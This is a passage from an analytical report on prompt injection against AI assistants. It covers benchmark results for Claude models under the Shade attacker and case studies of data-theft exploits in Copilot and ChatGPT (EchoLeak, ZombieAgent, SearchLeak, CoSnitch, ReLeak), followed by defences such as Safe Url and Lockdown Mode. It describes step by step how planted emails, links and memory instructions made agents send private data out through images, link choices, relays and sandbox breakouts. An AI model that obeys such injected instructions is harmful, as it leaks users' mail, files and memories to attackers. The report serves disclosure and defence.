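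Anthropic retested Opus 5 for the September card, sometimes with the same scenarios. In the table, the safeguard for the coding and desktop tests is the filter alone. For the browser tests it is auto mode, which combines the filter with the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Opus 5 | Card | Attempts, no safeguard | Scenarios, no safeguard | Attempts, with safeguard | Scenarios, with safeguard |
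|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | July | 0.56% | 13/40 | 0.18% | 4/40 |
| Coding, first Shade attacker | September | 2.68% | 27/40 | 0.39% | 11/40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | September | 90.93% | 40/40 | 18.21% | 40/40 |
| Desktop | July | 0.54% | 1/14 | 0.25% | 1/14 |
| Desktop | September | 0.18% | 1/14 | 0.18% | 1/14 |
| Browser | July | 3.70% | 11/129 | 0% | 0/129 |
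| Browser | September | 2.09% | 7/110 | 0% | 0/110 |

The largest change came from a stronger version of Shade, which raised the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the first version on these scenarios by attacking earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones. It trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The filter still stopped most attacks, but at least one attempt got past it in every scenario.

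Anthropic considers this attacker highly permissive and doesn't think the result represents real threats. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. The coding test also left out the classifier in auto mode, which is now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 18.21% figure may therefore overstate the risk to someone using that product. Even so, it shows that the earlier score was low partly because the first attacker was weaker. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker for its main coding test.

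The smaller rise in the coding results, from 0.56% to 2.68%, happened because a safeguard against hacking made the agent more vulnerable to injected instructions. Anthropic's newest models have a separate classifier that checks for requests related to hacking. When it blocks a request, the product can pass that request to Opus 4.8, an older model that is much easier to trick. The September tests included these handovers for the first time, and Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses in this test of Opus 5.

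Fable 5.1 had the same problem. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, all on requests that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 received about 64% of requests, so it must have followed the injected instructions in roughly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injected instructions in them.

That zero is encouraging, but Fable 5.1 faced only the attacks that the hacking classifier didn't send to Opus 4.8. An injected instruction in a coding task may well look like hacking to the classifier, and the results don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the attacks sent to Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attacks were weaker, the handovers made no visible difference. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs when Opus 4.8 answered and in 4 of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did.

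Gray Swan also found an error that affected some scores in earlier tests of the Claude 5 models. Runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before it acted. After the correction, attacks on Opus 5 without reasoning on the desktop succeeded in 3.57% of attempts, up from 0.39% in July. Handovers to Opus 4.8 could have contributed to the rise, but the correction is the likelier explanation because the rate with reasoning fell over the same period. A developer who turned reasoning off to save money might have relied on a figure about a ninth of the corrected one.

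### Are the models robust enough?

Some people took Opus 5 as a sign that prompt injection was nearly solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved injection in the browser, but noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

Newer models have continued to improve. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 had also improved. The Haiku result matters because companies often use cheap, fast models like it for repetitive work such as sorting mail.

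The tests are also harsh in some ways. The browser agent always encounters the attack, and Shade gets 200 attempts at scenarios it has trained on. One could argue that a product that stops every attack under those conditions should be safe enough in ordinary use.

The zero results in the browser tests are the best evidence for this view, but the attacks were not fully adaptive. According to the September card, testers developed them against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models with auto mode. The test therefore measures how auto mode handles attacks that nobody had revised to get past it. An attacker who could practise against auto mode might find attacks that succeed, as researchers did against most of the published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

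Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode, since a filter checks what comes in and a classifier checks what goes out. How much this helps depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If each missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if the misses were independent, but 10% would if the misses were identical. For example, the filter might let through an email that politely asks the assistant to send a report to a colleague's "new address", and the classifier might then allow the assistant's message because it resembles normal work.

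The Gray Swan scenarios and Anthropic's own tests cover coding, tools, desktops and browsers, but they don't reproduce any actual user's combination of mailbox, cloud drive and workplace chat. No test described in the July and September cards checks whether text planted in an agent's memory in one session affects what the agent does in a later one.

The scores suggest that models have not yet learned a general habit of ignoring instructions from outsiders. Such a habit would make this gap minor, because models could apply it to a connector they had never seen in a test. At its release, Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, according to Anthropic, but it followed nearly a third of the attacks in the browser test. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser test and worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 5 resisted one coding attacker almost completely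 but failed against the next nine times out of ten.

A general ability to notice injected instructions should carry over better than this across settings and attackers. The cards support choosing a resistant model and keeping its safeguards on, because both greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. But they are a poor reason to give an agent access to private files, strangers' messages and an open outbound channel, trusting the model to catch every attack.

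## Reports from deployed assistants

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to steal data through assistants that people already use. These findings apply to the products as sold, with their filters and permissions in place, and vendors usually confirm a flaw by fixing it. In the cases below, the researchers describe only their own demonstrations, not attacks carried out by others.

### EchoLeak

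Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the mail, files and chats that an employee can already open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, found that an outsider could take some of this data by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step.

EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only had to use the assistant as usual. The employee never opened the email, which sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, along with other material, to answer a question about work. The planted instructions made Copilot put sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image. Outlook or Teams tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, and this request carried the data out. Copilot already couldn't send mail on its own, so a ban on sending mail would not have helped.

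The attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it read like an ordinary business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some kinds of link. The last safeguard was a content security policy, which limits the sites from which the browser may load material. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Teams service that prepared previews and fetched outside addresses on request, so a Microsoft server delivered the data to the attacker.

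If the content security policy had not been bypassed, the employee would have had to click a link before any data leaked. A stricter preview service would have stopped the zero-click version, even though Copilot would still have followed the instructions in the email.

According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history. Copilot's default settings probably left most organisations at risk, although an organisation could configure Copilot to ignore outside email. The attack planted nothing in memory.

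Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. According to SC Media, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a real product but had no known victims. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak went further by getting through several layers of defence without needing a click.

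### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The security company Radware found two related flaws in ChatGPT. The first, ShadowLeak, affected the deep research agent when the user had connected it to Gmail. An email with nearly invisible text could make the agent send data from the inbox to an attacker. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *ShadowLeak Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen the theft on its own network.

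Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them, which prevented it from adding private data to the end.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this restriction. The agent could still choose which of the attacker's addresses to open, and its choices conveyed the data. A choice among k addresses can carry up to

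log₂ k bits

of information per request. Forbidding changes to the addresses slows the leak without stopping it. A slow leak can still do harm, because a six-digit security code contains only about 20 bits.

Radware demonstrated the attack with a hostile email, which needed no click, and with a hostile file that the user shared with ChatGPT. The attack could reach data in connected accounts such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as past chats and memories. In another demonstration, the agent collected email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same hostile message to each address.

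Memory made the attack persist. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. After the user shared Radware's hostile file once, the file added instructions to memory, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. The planted note in the earlier hotel example works the same way. Radware also altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice.

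Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later. OpenAI fixed the flaws on December 16, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its account in January 2026. According to Particle News, OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent may open and tightened the rules on connectors and memory.

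### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Attackers could exploit two flaws in Microsoft's assistants through a link instead of an email. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes the first, which the security company Varonis found in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The link led to Microsoft's site and contained text for the search box. Copilot treated this text as instructions, so one click made it search the victim's data on the attacker's behalf. It could reach mail, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

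As in EchoLeak, the data left in a request for an image. Microsoft made Copilot's answers safe to display only after they were finished, but the browser loaded the image while Copilot was still writing. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search servers then requested the attacker's URL. In Varonis's demonstration, the URL contained an email's subject line, which can be sensitive because some services put security codes there.

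This route is a problem for the designs described earlier that restrict where data can flow, because CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trustworthy and here the attacker wrote it. A policy that accepts any recipient named in the request would also accept the attacker's address. FIDES could still block the transfer if its labels listed who may read each email.

Microsoft assigned the flaw an identifier on June 4, 2026, and rated it critical on its own scale, The Next Web reported. It had fixed the flaw by mid-June. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 and classed it as needing no user interaction, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Microsoft's assessment fits the attack better,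 because Varonis's account describes a click. Taler doesn't say whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot ran the attacker's request as soon as the page loaded and continued even if the victim closed the tab. Copilot could read connected Gmail, Google Drive, Calendar and OneDrive accounts, along with past chats and memory. In one test, it retrieved an email that contained a password. It sent data out by putting it in the address of a web page requested through its ordinary tool for fetching and summarising pages.

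Through a separate weakness, hidden text on a hostile web page could add an instruction to Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. Changing a password or signing out did not remove the instruction. Varonis writes that it lasts forever, but also that the user can delete it in the settings. In one demonstration, a stored instruction made Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. Varonis also lists forwarding data from later chats as a possible effect, but gives no example of it. CoSnitch is therefore weaker evidence than ZombieAgent that memory can turn a single attack into repeated data theft.

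Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026. Varonis saw no evidence of exploitation. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so users had nothing to install, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Before the fix, users could have protected their mail by disconnecting it, but the flaw was not yet public.

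### ReLeak

After Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, the team that had found EchoLeak examined Microsoft 365 Copilot again. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an employee's ordinary question. All three could reach the information that the employee was allowed to see, but they used different methods to send it out.

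The first attack used an image and Bing, much like SearchLeak, but needed no click. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's servers processed the file in the background and followed the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Closing the chat would not have stopped this attack, even though it didn't use memory.

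The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft states in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves such environments. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The same interpreter is available to agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that those agents had the flaw.

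Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, dates the code interpreter fix to September 17, the generated files fix to November 11 and the images fix to November 15. The first fix therefore took 28 to 50 days, and the other two 83 to 109. Cato knew of no affected customers.

AI agents did part of the research under human direction. They wrote test cases, examined Copilot's refusals and revised the next attempt, which made the attacks adaptive.

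### The cases side by side

All the attacks in the table combined private data, an outsider's text and an outbound channel.

| Case | How the text arrived | Data within reach | Outbound channel | User's part | Persisted in memory | Fixed | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Work mail, files, chats | Image, relayed by Teams | Ordinary question | No | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
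| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Email | Gmail | Web address with data added | Research request | No | August 2025 | Demonstration only |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or file | Connected accounts, chats, memory | Choice of links to open | Ordinary request, or sharing a file | Yes, through a file | December 2025 | Demonstration only |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Work mail, calendar, files | Image, relayed by Bing | One click | No | By mid-June 2026 | Demonstration only |
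| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Link, or web page for memory | Connected mail, files and calendar, chats, memory | Fetching a web page | One click, or asking for a summary | Yes, through a web page | August 2026 | None seen by Varonis |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Work data open to the user | Image relayed by Bing, generated file, or code | Ordinary question | No | September to November 2026 | None known to Cato |

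Other researchers have reported similar flaws. Varonis found RovoBlast, a flaw that let one click make Atlassian's assistant Rovo leak data. Rovo can have access to Atlassian's own Jira and Confluence as well as Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack, so a single link could put services from several companies at risk. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier one-click theft of personal data through Copilot. Tenable, another security company, found several flaws in ChatGPT that exposed memories and chat history, sometimes when the user had only asked a question.

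Two attacks gave the attacker live control. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) demonstrates an attack that began when a user asked Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker could then send prompts into the chat, read the answers and decide what to ask next. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious skill (an add-on) that fetched commands from an attacker's server and sent back Outlook mail, SharePoint files or chat history. With live control, an attacker doesn't have to guess in advance which files the victim has. Checking documents and skills against a list of known attack texts is also less useful, because most of the attacker's instructions arrive after the check.

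### Why closing one channel leaves others

The outbound channels in the table are all ordinary web features that display pictures, open links, summarise pages and process documents. A company that checks only whether its assistant can send mail would miss them all.

Lists of approved sites can also fail in a way that *Silent Egress* did not test. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks, the data went through an approved Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses. Such a list closes the channel only if no site on it will forward a request to a site outside the list.

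A fix can stop an attack but leave open the channel it used, because an attack usually needs several weaknesses at once. SearchLeak needed Copilot to obey the instructions in the link, the browser to load the image early and Bing to fetch the attacker's address. Repairing any one of these weaknesses would have stopped it, and Varonis doesn't say which ones Microsoft repaired. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by the middle of June. About six weeks later, Cato began sending Microsoft reports, which included another attack that sent data out through Bing. Microsoft may have stopped SearchLeak by repairing one of the other weaknesses, or Cato may have found a different way to use Bing.

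After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped the agent in ChatGPT from writing its own addresses for outbound requests, but the agent could still choose among addresses supplied by the attacker. Limiting who can receive a request is a stronger protection than limiting the form the request takes.

New features add more outbound channels. Two of the ReLeak attacks depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Both features are useful and neither looks like a way to communicate, but each adds to the possible routes for theft counted earlier.

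More hopefully, these cases suggest that the defences make attacks harder, though the effort required may be falling. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot, one of them told Fortune (2025), and EchoLeak needed several bypasses. The vendors also fixed every flaw in the table. But the ReLeak team had help from AI agents, and Varonis found CoSnitch partly by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. Copilot's explanations of its refusals revealed the undocumented feature that made the attack possible. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

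The timing of the leaks also limits what users can do. With SearchLeak, the data left before the answer was complete, so a user who read the final answer carefully would be too late to stop it. With ReLeak's generated files, the data left after the conversation, and the same user might notice nothing wrong.

### Attempts and confirmed thefts

A hostile email found in a real mailbox is evidence of an attempted attack, but it doesn't show that an assistant read the email, followed its instructions or sent anything out. To confirm a theft, an investigator needs evidence that private data reached someone who wasn't allowed to have it, such as the vendor's record of the request or the attacker's copy of the data.

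Neither Microsoft nor the researchers reported any real thefts through EchoLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak. Microsoft runs the services that relayed EchoLeak's data and could search their records for unusual requests, so its statement is fairly good evidence, although it has an interest in reporting no victims. Varonis and Cato could see much less of what happened in other companies' accounts, so their statements mostly mean that they knew of no cases.

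News reports can make this difference unclear. According to Faisal's opening summary, Microsoft said that no ReLeak customers were affected. But the body of the article attributes the statement to Cato, which said only that it knew of no affected customers.

Accounts of ZombieAgent conflict more seriously. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that data thefts occurred before the fix. The entry's summary is marked as AI-generated and carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Radware, which found the flaw, describes only its own demonstrations. The entry probably misreports these as real thefts, so it should not count as evidence that any thefts occurred.

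Attackers have used flaws in AI agents against real targets. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline, which installed the agent OpenClaw on users' computers. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how a stranger could put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, get Cline's issue-sorting agent to follow them, and then obtain such a credential. The attacker probably got the credential this way. The compromise of the product is confirmed, but the stolen item was a company's credential, not a user's mail or files.

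### What a case report can prove

One working demonstration is enough to prove that an attack route existed in a particular product at a particular time. The evidence is especially strong when someone other than the finder confirms it, as Bugcrowd did for ZombieAgent and Microsoft did by fixing the flaws in Copilot. These cases also show that laboratory findings can apply to deployed products. Laboratory experiments often use simplified agents with few safeguards, but commercial products with several layers of defence have leaked data in the same basic way.

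A demonstration says much less about how often an attack would succeed. Radware gives a success rate of 100% for one version of ZombieAgent but doesn't give the number of trials. If an attack succeeds in all of n independent trials, the 95% lower bound on its true success rate is

0.05^(1/n)

If an attack succeeds in every trial, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 37% for three trials, 74% for ten and 95% for 59. The claim could therefore describe an attack that almost never fails or one that works a little more than a third of the time. Even a precise figure would apply only to the researchers' set-up. A real attacker's email might end up in a spam folder, or the user might never ask a question that makes the assistant retrieve it.

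The number of thefts in a month depends on how many hostile messages attackers send, how many of those an assistant reads, how often it obeys them and how often the data gets out. The case reports show that assistants can obey hostile messages and that data can get out. They don't count the hostile messages, so nobody can estimate an ordinary user's risk from them.

Counting published flaws doesn't measure the share of products that are vulnerable either. Researchers choose what to test and seldom publish failed attacks. They also return to products they know. Varonis found four of the flaws named here, and Cato's team and Radware each found two sets. Copilot may appear often because it is widely used and connected to valuable data, so these cases don't justify ranking it below assistants that fewer people have examined.

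Severity scores are similarly limited because they describe how bad an attack could be and what it requires, not how likely it is. The scores can also change when people judge the same facts differently, as SearchLeak's two ratings show. The rating for ReLeak's code interpreter flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review.

Many of the companies that found these flaws sell protection against them. Radware uses its report to invite readers to test its security product for agents, and Varonis offers a demonstration at the end of its own. Aim's researchers told Fortune that they had looked for flaws in Copilot to develop guardrails. Selling protection gives these companies a reason to choose alarming names and stress the worst outcome, as when Varonis says that a memory the user can delete lasts "forever". It also gives them the money and expertise to find flaws that the assistants' vendors missed.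 Their accounts of what leaked and through which channel deserve more trust than their accounts of the danger, because the assistants' vendors can test what leaked and how, and would have good reason to dispute a false claim about it.

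## Limits on sending, remembering and acting without approval

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent by limiting which addresses ChatGPT could open and when it could use memory, so neither fix depended on the model recognising a hostile email. OpenAI's newer products have more such limits, and rules about when an agent must ask the user first. The limits on sending are the most dependable because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model has read, while approval is the least dependable because a person has to notice that something is wrong.

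### Loading only addresses that are already public

An agent can leak data just by requesting a web address with that data in it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents would load an address automatically only if that exact address was already public. An address that existed independently of the user's conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The check works as follows:

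1. A crawler, the kind of program that search engines use to find pages, scans the public web and records the addresses it sees. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open a page or display an image, software looks for the exact address in the crawler's record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the address, with a warning that it may include information from the conversation.

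A hostile email might tell the example assistant to add the user's tax number to a web address on the attacker's server. The crawler can't have encountered the resulting address, because it didn't exist until the assistant composed it, so the request goes out only if the user approves it.

A list of trusted sites is a more obvious defence, and such a list stopped every leak in *Silent Egress*. But many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's server. Checking the exact address deals with this, because adding private data to a redirect link also makes it a new address. Short lists also block so many harmless pages that users learn to click through the warnings.

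In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes that he reported the image version of this leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft responded that May with a content security policy that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images. EchoLeak and SearchLeak later got data past such policies in another Microsoft assistant, through services the policies allowed.

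OpenAI's rule still lets an agent choose among public addresses, and the choice can convey data, as it did in ZombieAgent. According to daily.dev's summary of Rehberger's post, he expects attackers to find ways around the rule and suggests also serving pages from a cache and refusing to load the same address twice in a session. The cache is the stronger addition because the attacker's server receives no request when the agent opens a cached page.

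The rule also covers only requests that OpenAI's own software makes, not the link previews that messaging apps fetch. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw used through Telegram is exposed to leaks through link previews by default. A user who turns off previews loses only the title and picture.

OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on how many leaks were stopped or how many harmless pages were blocked. The main inconvenience probably comes from pages made for one person, such as parcel-tracking pages, because a crawler would rarely have seen them.

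In March, OpenAI called this safeguard Safe Url and wrote that it also applies to navigation and bookmarks in Atlas and to searches in deep research. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses.

### Networks, recipients and connectors

The terminal in ChatGPT agent had tighter limits at launch. OpenAI allowed it to make only GET requests, which fetch content, and only for images, certain datasets and related information. Limiting it to GET requests does little to prevent data theft, because the requested URL can itself carry data. Protection depends on where the requests can go, and the system card doesn't specify which sites the images could come from.

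Developers who turn on internet access in Codex can list the sites and kinds of request they want to allow, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on internet access in Codex and on some other settings whose dangers the industry has not fully addressed.

For email, the most useful limit is on who can receive it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a small vendor's connector for Proton mailboxes. In the connector's middle setting, the agent can file, label and draft messages but has none of the five tools that send them, so an injected instruction can't make it use those tools.

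When sending is turned on, the connector checks where the recipient's address has appeared. The agent may write to an address from a message's sender, recipient or reply fields, but not to one that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a file that the agent can't edit. This rule stops the agent from forwarding invoices to a new address because an email told it to. It gives much less protection if the attacker is willing to receive the data at the address that sent the hostile email, because that address is in the sender field. A list of allowed addresses written by the user doesn't have this weakness, but the user has to add every new contact.

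Companies can set limits like these for the agents they build in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that administrators can restrict the values an agent puts in its requests to a connected app. Where the app allows it, such a restriction could stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels for connectors:

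- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" requires it only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets minor changes through, while riskier ones may need approval or be refused.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts for supported actions.

OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need more review. With "Allow read actions", the example assistant could open the tax documents without asking but would have to ask before emailing them.

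A read-only connector is safer, but its search queries can still carry data to whoever runs the server, as in Rehberger's test of deep research. A query to Google Drive goes to Google, so the attacker gains nothing from it directly, but it returns private files that the agent could then send out through another tool.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest setting, closes many channels at once. It came to ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits the display of images. On personal accounts, it blocks ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or making changes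 to them when doing so would conflict with the setting's protections.

In Matsuoka's terms, Lockdown Mode breaks E, the outbound channel, but not T, so planted text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this and does not promise that data theft is impossible, since enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features might still let data out.

Software enforces these restrictions the same way every time, so an attack success rate would be a poor measure of them. They could still fail if OpenAI has missed a channel. Microsoft believed that Copilot's code interpreter had no network access until the ReLeak researchers broke out of it.

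OpenAI deliberately left some gaps in Lockdown Mode. In company workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe enough. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything where an attacker might see it. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect Codex's network access.

The setting doesn't change memory either. If ChatGPT saved a planted instruction during a locked-down chat, the instruction could take effect in a later chat with the setting off. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat in a few clicks, and someone who does this whenever a task needs the live web would have little protection against instructions already in memory.

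These limits make an assistant like the one in the example much less useful, because it is meant to read live mail and act on it. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams who handle sensitive data.

### What happened to memory

OpenAI left memory off in ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and said it might revisit the decision. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI now says the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which it released in July 2026.

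*Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Work uses memory. ChatGPT maintains a profile of the user and gives it to the agent at the start of each task. The agent can use the profile but can't edit it, and a separate tool gives it excerpts from earlier conversations. Shlok, an outsider, inferred this design by probing the product about three weeks after its release.

If this is right, OpenAI has given up the protection it chose in 2025, when it worried that an injection could steal data from memory. The agent now begins each task with private facts in its prompt. The ban on editing addresses the other danger, that an injected instruction makes the agent write a note for a later session. Attackers still have an indirect route into memory, because ChatGPT updates it automatically. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the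 possible sources, and a stranger can send email to a Gmail inbox.

Atlas's agent can also use memories of the sites a user has visited, if the user has turned memories on. Users can hide a page from ChatGPT to keep it out of these memories. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode for tasks that need no accounts, in which the agent ignores existing cookies. In this mode, an attack can reach much less private data.

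Several products now divide memory into compartments. In a ChatGPT project with project-only memory, chats can draw on one another but not on anything outside the project, and outside chats can't draw on them. If the user did all tax work in such a project, the planted hotel note from the earlier example could not reach it. Malicious instructions in a document added to the project still could. The user would also have to repeat facts that ChatGPT has saved outside the project.

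Workspace agents keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack. In Slack, this stops text from spreading between channels, but one person's message could still affect what the agent does for everyone else in the same channel.

Temporary chats don't create memories, and by default they don't use existing memories or connected apps. This makes them suitable for reading a suspicious web page, but they can't sort mail without a connected mail app. Since August 2026, users have been able to bring memories and apps into a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Doing so makes the chat more useful but puts private data back within reach of injected instructions.

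It is hard to check what an assistant has remembered. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a summary of each user's memory that the user can review and correct, as reported in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026). Both the summary and the list of sources under a personalised answer may omit details. A user can find and correct a false fact in the summary, but seeing no planted instruction in it is poor evidence that memory contains none. The older list of separate saved memories is easier to inspect, and some users can still switch back to it.

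OpenAI gives no fixed period after which an unused memory expires. Expiry would be useful, since the attacks in *Trojan Hippo Bench* still worked after 100 unrelated sessions. To remove a fact completely, a user must delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copy in files or connected apps. If a user turns memory off, keeps the old chats and later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats, which could bring back text planted in an attack.

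### When the agent asks

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before completing an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. In the 2025 tests, it asked in 91.0% of the relevant cases, which was no clear improvement over the two versions of Operator (90.8% and 92.1%). OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The agent asked 99.9% of the time for high-stakes communications, and always for financial transactions and changes to permissions.

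These scores measure whether the agent asks. They don't measure whether the user notices an attack. If the agent asks about a share *a* of harmful actions, and the user refuses a share *n* of those requests, then

share of harmful actions stopped = a × n

Suppose users refuse half of the harmful requests they see. An agent that asks for approval 91.0% of the time then stops 45.5% of harmful actions, and one that asks 99.9% of the time stops just under 50%. If users refused 90% instead, the agent that asks 91.0% of the time would stop about 82%. Once an agent asks most of the time, nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in *n*, the share of harmful requests that users refuse, which the card doesn't report.

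The system card also presents these scores as a safeguard against the agent's own mistakes, but an agent under attack may behave differently. If asking for approval is a learned behavior, an injection that persuades the model to send the documents might also persuade it not to ask. Considus's connector has this problem, because the assistant itself reports that the user has confirmed a message. Its developer calls the confirmation "a speed bump and not a wall". Software that holds the message until the user presses a button is harder to bypass.

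Watch Mode paused ChatGPT agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. It came on when the agent used its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as a logged-in mailbox or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI's security chief described a similar mode for Atlas, and Willison objected that logged-in agents leave security decisions to their users, which he considered unfair to almost all of them. A user may also keep a tab active without reading it, and a request that carries data in its URL may finish before even an attentive user can react.

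OpenAI's newer agents are meant to work unsupervised. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT Work can continue a browser task after the user has closed the computer. It stops when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. By default it asks before visiting a new website, and separately before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that stay on between conversations and do some things without asking, within limits the user sets. Users of agents like these answer a few well-chosen approval requests instead of supervising continuously, so it matters more that they read each one.

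### Whether the user notices

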